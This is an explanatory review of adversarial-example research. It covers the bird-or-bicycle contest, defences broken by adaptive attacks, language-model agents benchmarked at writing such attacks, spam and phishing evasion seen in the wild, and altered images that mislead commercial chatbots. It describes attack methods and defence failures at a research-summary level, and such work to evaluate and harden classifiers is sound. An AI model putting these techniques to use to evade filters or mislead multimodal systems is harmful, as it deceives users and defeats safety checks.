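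Qin and colleagues found that γ was around 10 in CIFAR-10 networks trained against one or two gradient steps, and around 0.1 in those trained against four or more. They also compared two large networks under weak and very strong attacks, with changes of up to 8 out of 255. Accuracy fell from 57.9% under the weak attack to 49.8% under the strong one for the network with ordinary adversarial training, and from 56.4% to 52.8% for the regularised network. The smaller drop suggests that less of the regularised network's apparent robustness came from misleading gradients.

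This result is also far below the perfect scores of the warm-up. The warm-up had two classes instead of ten, let the classifier skip a fifth of the pictures, and included no attack that used the classifier's true gradient, although the real contest would give attackers the weights.

### How little a perfect score proves

The formula for guess-and-check also shows how large an error rate p a perfect score could hide. Setting the chance of no errors in n independent pictures to 5% gives the largest rate that the score leaves reasonably open:

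$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 pictures this is 0.3%, and for the 100 boundary pictures it is 3%. If the score counts only the 80% of pictures on which the classifier is most confident, the figures rise to about 0.37% and 3.7%.

An error rate of 0.3% would be excellent for most purposes but too high for the contest. A team that submitted ten such pictures a day for 90 days, without checking them beforehand, would have a 93% chance of at least one break. If the team checked its pictures first, it would need only one day to get a break.

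These limits also apply only to the attack that produced the pictures. A score of 100% under SPSA does not bound errors under recolouring, or under a better search of the same norm ball. Brown and colleagues demonstrated the second problem with a "defence" a few lines long that adds random noise to the picture, runs an undefended network, and reports 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other.

Adding noise and rounding the output completely stopped two of the three attacks, the boundary attack and SPSA. The noise keeps shifting the border between the classes slightly, so the boundary attack cannot follow it. The rounding hides the small changes in confidence that SPSA measures, so its estimated gradient is usually zero. Neither change works against the spatial attack, which tries every combination in its grid. An attacker who read the code would remove the rounding, average over the noise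 and find the original network's errors.

Nothing suggests that Qin and Uesato's entry depended on tricks like these, since its main component penalises misleading gradients. But the results from two of the warm-up's three attacks could not have shown whether it did.

### Whether the full contest took place

In April 2020 the project's home page reported that the DeepMind team claimed to have solved the warm-up. The organisers were verifying the entry with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. According to Ecosyste.ms, Brown and colleagues' repository was last changed on 17 September 2020 and now belongs to the account of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. A listing updated in December 2025 gives the same date for the last change.

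The full contest probably never took place, since neither record contains a staked defence, a prize or a result from it. This absence is the only evidence, and the organisers don't seem to have announced a cancellation. If the contest never ran, the strictest public test of the bird-or-bicycle goal is still a warm-up with three fixed attacks.

### The ImageNet competition of 2021

An attackers-only competition ran three years after the announcement. The Chinese company Alibaba and Tsinghua University organised it for CVPR, a computer vision conference. It was the second track of a larger event whose first track, according to Alibaba Security's *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI*, was white-box attacks on defended models.

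Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe the rules. Contestants altered ImageNet photographs that the target networks labelled correctly, 5,000 in each of three stages. The targets were ordinary high-performing networks whose only protection was to blur and pad each picture, and any wrong label counted. In the first two stages, a program scored the pictures:

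$$\text{score} = 100 \times S_{\text{success}} \times S_{\text{natural}} \times S_{\text{similar}}$$

The first factor is the share of pictures that fooled the networks. The second compares the statistics of the altered pictures with those of the originals. The third falls as the LPIPS distance from the original grows, and reaches zero at a distance of 0.7. Chen and colleagues added this third factor to stop contestants from submitting difficult pictures they had found online. It also rules out guess-and-check, and a newly generated picture of a bird would earn little or nothing under it. These attackers therefore had much less freedom than the bird-or-bicycle rules allow.

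In the final stage, five human annotators compared each picture that fooled the target with its original. A picture scored zero if most of them thought the content had changed, and otherwise up to one point based on its average quality rating. The organisers received 3,007 submissions from about a hundred teams. These are the results of the top five.

| Team | Networks fooled, second stage | Machine score, second stage | Human score, final stage |
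|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv had the fourth-best machine score of these five but came second with human judges. This change in ranking fits the finding in *SCOOTER* that automatic quality measures are a poor substitute for human judgment, though the teams could have changed their methods between stages.

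AdvRandom won with a norm-ball attack. For each photograph, it tried pixel changes of up to 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 out of 255, stopping at the first size that made a separate set of networks give the true class less than 1% confidence. This was a sensible way to maximise the score, since the rules rewarded pictures close to their originals, but it is weak evidence about unrestricted attacks. The result shows that undefended networks were easy to fool in 2021, but not which of the many other ways of making a picture would work best against a defence.

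### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Most evidence about whether defences hold up comes from researchers attacking each other's published work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker has to start again. They compare this to a final evaluation on test data, which loses its value if the developer keeps adjusting the model afterwards.

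Detectors are the closest of these defences to the bird-or-bicycle task, because they reject suspicious pictures. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Six were significantly less effective than believed even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. When the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

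One of their attacks shows why a separate detector is such weak protection. Let Z(x) be the classifier's scores, and let D(x) be a detector score that is positive when the detector would reject the picture. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single classifier with one extra class, "rejected", whose score is

$$\left(D(x) + 1\right)\,\max_i Z(x)_i$$

Suppose a picture of a bird scores 4 for bird and 7 for bicycle. If the detector's output D is 0.5, "rejected" scores 10.5 and wins. If the attacker can lower D to −0.2, "rejected" scores only 5.6 and the system answers "bicycle". An ordinary gradient attack on the combined scores searches for a picture that fools both the classifier and the detector, and it succeeded every time against this detector on handwritten digits. The hard part was choosing the function for the attack to optimise, and a more obvious choice often made a defence look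 much stronger than it was.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that don't lead an attacker to the classifier's errors, and that Athalye and colleagues got around all seven.

By 2020 most defenders were trying adaptive attacks on their own work, but their tests often missed attacks that worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defences from leading conferences, each of which had an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence.

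Researchers choose targets they expect to break and rarely publish failed attacks, so we can't use the published record to estimate what share of all defences would fail. The record does show that peer review and the designers' own evaluation are not enough to establish that a defence works.

### A defence with convincing pictures

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, looked unusually promising. It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and attaches a small classifier to each of several layers of the network. A rule named CrossMax then adjusts the layers' scores and takes the third-highest for each class, so that one or two fooled layers cannot determine the answer.

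The defence did well against AutoAttack. The visual evidence for it was also persuasive. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a blank image and altered it to raise the network's confidence in "cat", cat-like features appeared.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the attack used in the defense's original evaluation. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was guaranteed to have a misclassified image nearby, then ran the attack. It found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claimed robustness.

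They then built a stronger attack from known parts. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images with pixel values changed by up to 8 out of 255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
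| The same, with gradients averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from generating adversarial images against a copy of the defence without CrossMax. Images that fooled this simpler copy usually fooled the full defence too, so CrossMax had mostly been making errors harder for the attacker to find.

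Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust networks often produce cat-like features, but a network can produce them and still have very little robustness. This also weakens the visual evidence for RATIO, whose networks became confident in a class only after that class's features had appeared.

Fort, one of the defence's designers, found a bug in the first version of this evaluation that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The corrected attack saves its pictures to disk, and a separate program checks the size of the changes and runs the defence on the pictures. Unrestricted attacks have no size limit to check, so the equivalent safeguard is to have people label the pictures.

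### Automating the attacks

If breaking each defence takes weeks of an expert's time, most defences will never be properly tested. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents built on language models can break them instead. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write an attack that keeps its changes to each image within a norm ball.

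An earlier version of the paper describes how Carlini and colleagues chose the defences. They searched more than 600,000 preprints and, after manual checks, kept 211 defence papers with public code. Most of that code would not run after a few hours' work, usually because it needed outdated software. They got 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 defences that Google researchers had rewritten as clear teaching exercises. A defence counts as broken when the attack lowers its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

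| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Original research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns comes largely from software problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single agent in the earlier version, got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in an attackable form and made 22 of them differentiable. It completed a useful single-step attack on 13 and broke 11. No agent in that version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that release lacked.

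An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore poor evidence that the defence is strong. A successful attack is better evidence that it is weak, but Carlini and colleagues warn that some of their implementations were simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one doesn't prove that the original defence is weak.

The results also show that some adaptive attacks can evidently be automated, which qualifies the claim of Tramèr and colleagues that they cannot. The scores date from mid-2025, and coding agents have improved considerably since, so today's agents would probably break more defenses. In the earlier version, each attempt cost between about $0.50 and $4, which every developer can afford before publishing. However, the benchmark covers only norm-ball attacks, because a program can check those without human judges.

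### When the goal is less definite

Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that failed under later analysis. Zhang and colleagues name three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, certification and randomised smoothing. All three protect sets of images that a developer defines in advance. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, smoothing usually certifies robustness to changes too small for people to see.

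Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that researchers have moved on to less definite problems before solving this one. They focus mainly on language models, where the goal might be to prevent any harmful answer to any input. People disagree about what is harmful, attackers can write whatever they like, and no formula gives the attacker a gradient towards success. Evaluators often use a second language model as the judge, and a successful attack may fool that model too.

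One opposing view they report is that preventing a single kind of behaviour may be conceptually simpler than labelling every input correctly. The bird-or-bicycle goal depends on a similar hope, because it forbids only one kind of mistake.

On their scale the goal falls somewhere in the middle. The attacker can submit anything, as with language models, but judges can still determine success by unanimous agreement. This depends on the judges being people. Rando and colleagues point out that if the judge is a model, a defence could contain the same model and reject whatever it would flag, which would make the defence's score perfect by definition. If the organisers of a bird-or-bicycle contest replaced the taskers with a neural network, a defender could submit a copy of that network and never lose.

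## Observations of attacks on deployed image classifiers

People who attack classifiers in contests and research papers want a prize or a publication, while those who evade them for profit want to get an advertisement or a fake login page past a filter, and any picture that gets through will do. A few studies have collected pictures used for profit, and they look very different from most of those in the attack literature.

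### Explicit advertisements on social media

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied sexually explicit advertisements that spammers had distorted to get past automatic filters. Between March and August 2018, the researchers downloaded 4,042,698 images from two Chinese sites that ban explicit pictures, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo.

Yuan and colleagues built a tool to search the images. It kept pictures that contained text or a QR code, since an advertisement needs contact details. It then located each person in the picture and looked for explicit content there, because spammers must leave some of it visible to attract customers. It ran each explicit picture through four widely used filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one filter missed.

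The search found 4,353 pictures, or about one in 930. The table shows how spammers had distorted them.

| Distortion | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick wall | 3.0% |
| Semi-transparent overlay | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many pictures combine distortions, and 816 had at least three. People can easily see all of these distortions, but customers only have to recognise what the picture shows.

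More than a third of the pictures (35.6%) got past all four filters, and no single filter caught more than 39.7%. These rates understate how well the filters detect explicit pictures in general, because the tool discarded every picture that all four caught. But when Yuan and colleagues applied five of the distortions to 250 ordinary explicit pictures, the filters from Google and Yahoo both became less effective.

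They also looked for pictures with barely visible changes that got past all four filters, and found none. To check that their tool could detect such pictures, they made 200 with a gradient attack on Yahoo's filter, and the tool found 196. The tool is therefore unlikely to have missed many pictures of that kind, though the check used only one attack on one filter. They concluded that spammers probably rely on a fixed set of distortions rather than gradients.

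Spammers also reused images that worked. In one case, 251 accounts posted the same picture a total of 4,171 times, and the largest campaign used 1,238 variants of a single image. This fits the warning by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker who finds one misclassified image can keep submitting it.

The numbers may not apply elsewhere. A smaller search of 80,000 images on Twitter found only six distorted advertisements, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that China's stricter rules give spammers more reason to distort them. In a hand-labelled test, the tool missed 15% of the distorted advertisements, and 91% of the pictures it flagged were correct. Half of the test pictures were distorted advertisements, so false alarms could be a larger share of flagged pictures in a crawl where such advertisements are rare. However, Yuan and colleagues describe more than 4,000 of their finds as confirmed.

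### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines phishing pages that had confused a security company's detector. The detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of the page, for example to recognise logos. When the result is uncertain, it sends the page to human analysts, which amounts to abstaining.

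In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that an attacker might have designed to confuse it. The others they reviewed were unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

Of the 100 pages, 25 showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurred logo and 20 used cropping. Sixteen left out the company's name, and 13 had no logo. Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text on a page, and phishers have used them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that attackers used gradient calculations to make any of the pages, but concede that they cannot prove this because only the attackers know for certain.

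The sample also leaves out the most successful attacks, because phishing pages that the detector confidently classified as harmless never reached the analysts. The study therefore describes attacks that made the detector abstain, and we can't learn from it how attackers cause confident mistakes.

A phishing page has to convince visitors as well as evade the detector, and a crude change that achieves evasion may also put people off. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, studied how people respond to pages altered to evade detection.

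Many deployed systems are also hard to attack with the methods that researchers use. Apruzzese and colleagues report that Facebook has four layers of defence against spam, and that classifiers that examine content are the last. The earlier layers look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behaviour. An attack that needs hundreds of queries per picture would probably trigger the first layer, and a blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer blocked them.

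Some classifiers are much easier to study than Facebook's. According to *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Google has added a neural image classifier to Chrome's phishing detector. Anyone can install Chrome and experiment with it in private, so it is more reasonable to assume that its attackers are well informed.

Records of AI failures contain few attacks of the kind that researchers study. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports, but Apruzzese and colleagues found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malicious intent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion,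 still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that real intruders use gradients, and adds no new observations.

Field studies can show that attackers use a particular trick, but not that they avoid all others, because evasions that nobody notices go unreported. This matters most for barely visible changes, which are the hardest to notice. The two main samples also date from 2018 and 2022, before image generators were as good and as easy to use as they are now. A spammer today could generate new pictures instead of distorting old ones.

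### The case for starting from real attackers

The field studies support Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 argument that a defence improves security only if it stops something an attacker would otherwise do. Attackers choose the easiest method that works, which is rarely a tiny change to a photograph that somebody else picked. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. This requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle.

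Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to change an image in a way people could not detect, and found no convincing example. A subtle change often helps an attacker, but an attacker who can't succeed with one can usually make an obvious change or start from a different picture.

They also argue that training against small changes can make a system less secure. Many such defences increase errors on ordinary photographs, which makes guess-and-check attacks easier. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a picture shows a hot dog, fooled it with a granola bar and with a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without machine learning expertise.

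Gilmer and colleagues also tried larger changes on the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence of its kind. Altering only the background around each digit reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing random lines across the digits caused an error after a median of six tries.

One of the paper's own authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagrees with part of this. In his view, the share of images that a classifier gets wrong matters less for security than how easily attackers can find and repeat its errors. Whether to accept lower accuracy on ordinary images depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose a defence loses a percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains b points on attacked ones. It improves overall accuracy if the share of attacked images is greater than

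$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

A defence that loses 3 points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains 57 on attackers' images is worthwhile if more than 5% of images come from attackers. For one published defence the threshold was 7.1%, assuming attackers made only small pixel changes. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so it does not apply where a single error could be catastrophic.

The bird-or-bicycle task addresses some of these objections because its attacker, like a spammer, may submit any picture with the right content. It is less realistic in other ways, since few attackers have a filter's weights and they would gain little from getting a bird classified as a bicycle.

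### Accidents and attackers not yet seen

Defenders of a worst-case goal can reply that it also covers accidents, as Brown and colleagues intended, and that it is not a prediction of what attackers will do. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the wind blows stop signs over and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Most of the phishing pages that the researchers inspected had confused the detector because they were unfamiliar, not because anyone had designed them to. Gilmer and colleagues agree that errors found by attackers "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible", in a closing passage that Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019) reprints.

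Attackers may also change their methods. Spammers blur and rotate pictures because these easy tricks still work. If filters learned to handle them, spammers would have a reason to try harder attacks, some of which AI agents are already making easier. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future. The whole reply is more convincing for the unrestricted goal than for norm balls, because a fallen sign or a new logo lies far outside them.

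Realistic threat models are also hard to test. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only 20% included experiments on real systems. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that badly chosen objectives have held back research on robustness, and calls for simpler ones for language models. The bird-or-bicycle goal is artificial, but anyone with the classifier and a panel of judges can check whether an attack has succeeded.

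### Altered images given to multimodal models

By 2026, chatbots that accept images had given attackers a reason to alter images in ways that people cannot see. Many people now ask these chatbots to check a news photograph, identify a person or compare products. A user might distrust the answer if the picture looked doctored, but a picture that looks normal gives no sign that the model has misread it.

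*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* tested six commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without access to their weights. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or accept explicit images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. In other examples, a model labelled a picture of a real news event as fake, described a drug as safe during pregnancy when it can harm a foetus, or recommended the product the attacker had chosen. The researchers consider their success rates lower bounds, because a real attacker could test several versions of a picture in private and use the best one.

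Attacks that use altered pictures have limits. In one test, the researchers used a headline about a billionaire's death to try to make Grok confirm that a particular man had died. Grok rejected the claim because it found no other reports of the death. When asked only who the picture showed, however, Grok named the man, and anyone who had read the headline could wrongly conclude that he had died.

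Gilmer and colleagues claim that attackers don't need to make their changes invisible. The paper weakens this claim for only some of its attacks. An attacker who wants to get an explicit image past a filter still gains nothing by making the change invisible. The tests also show only what researchers can do to commercial models, and they aren't observations of attacks by criminals.

### Filters with one costly mistake

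For many filters, one kind of mistake matters much more than the other. If a filter for explicit images wrongly holds back a holiday photograph, a reviewer can release it, but an explicit picture that gets through may reach thousands of people. For email, by contrast, Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important message is worse than letting spam through. Developers of such filters already have to decide which mistake to prevent, so a guarantee for chosen classes would be useful to them, as would the one-sided certificates designed for malware.

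An explicit-image filter's rule would be never to pass a clearly explicit picture as harmless. Abstaining would mean sending the picture to a person, which takes reviewers' time. The 9,174 doubtful phishing pages came to about 300 a day. An attacker who submitted many doubtful pictures could overwhelm the filter's reviewers. Facebook can also respond to suspicious activity automatically, for example by showing the user a CAPTCHA or limiting how often an account can post.

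The classes are also less clear-cut than birds and bicycles. In testing, the false alarms from Yuan and colleagues' tool included comic books, athletes and photographs of hands and feet, and people may disagree about which such pictures are explicit. A guarantee could therefore cover only pictures on which all judges agree. Many of the spammers' pictures would probably qualify despite their distortions, because an advertisement that customers can't recognise is useless to the spammer.
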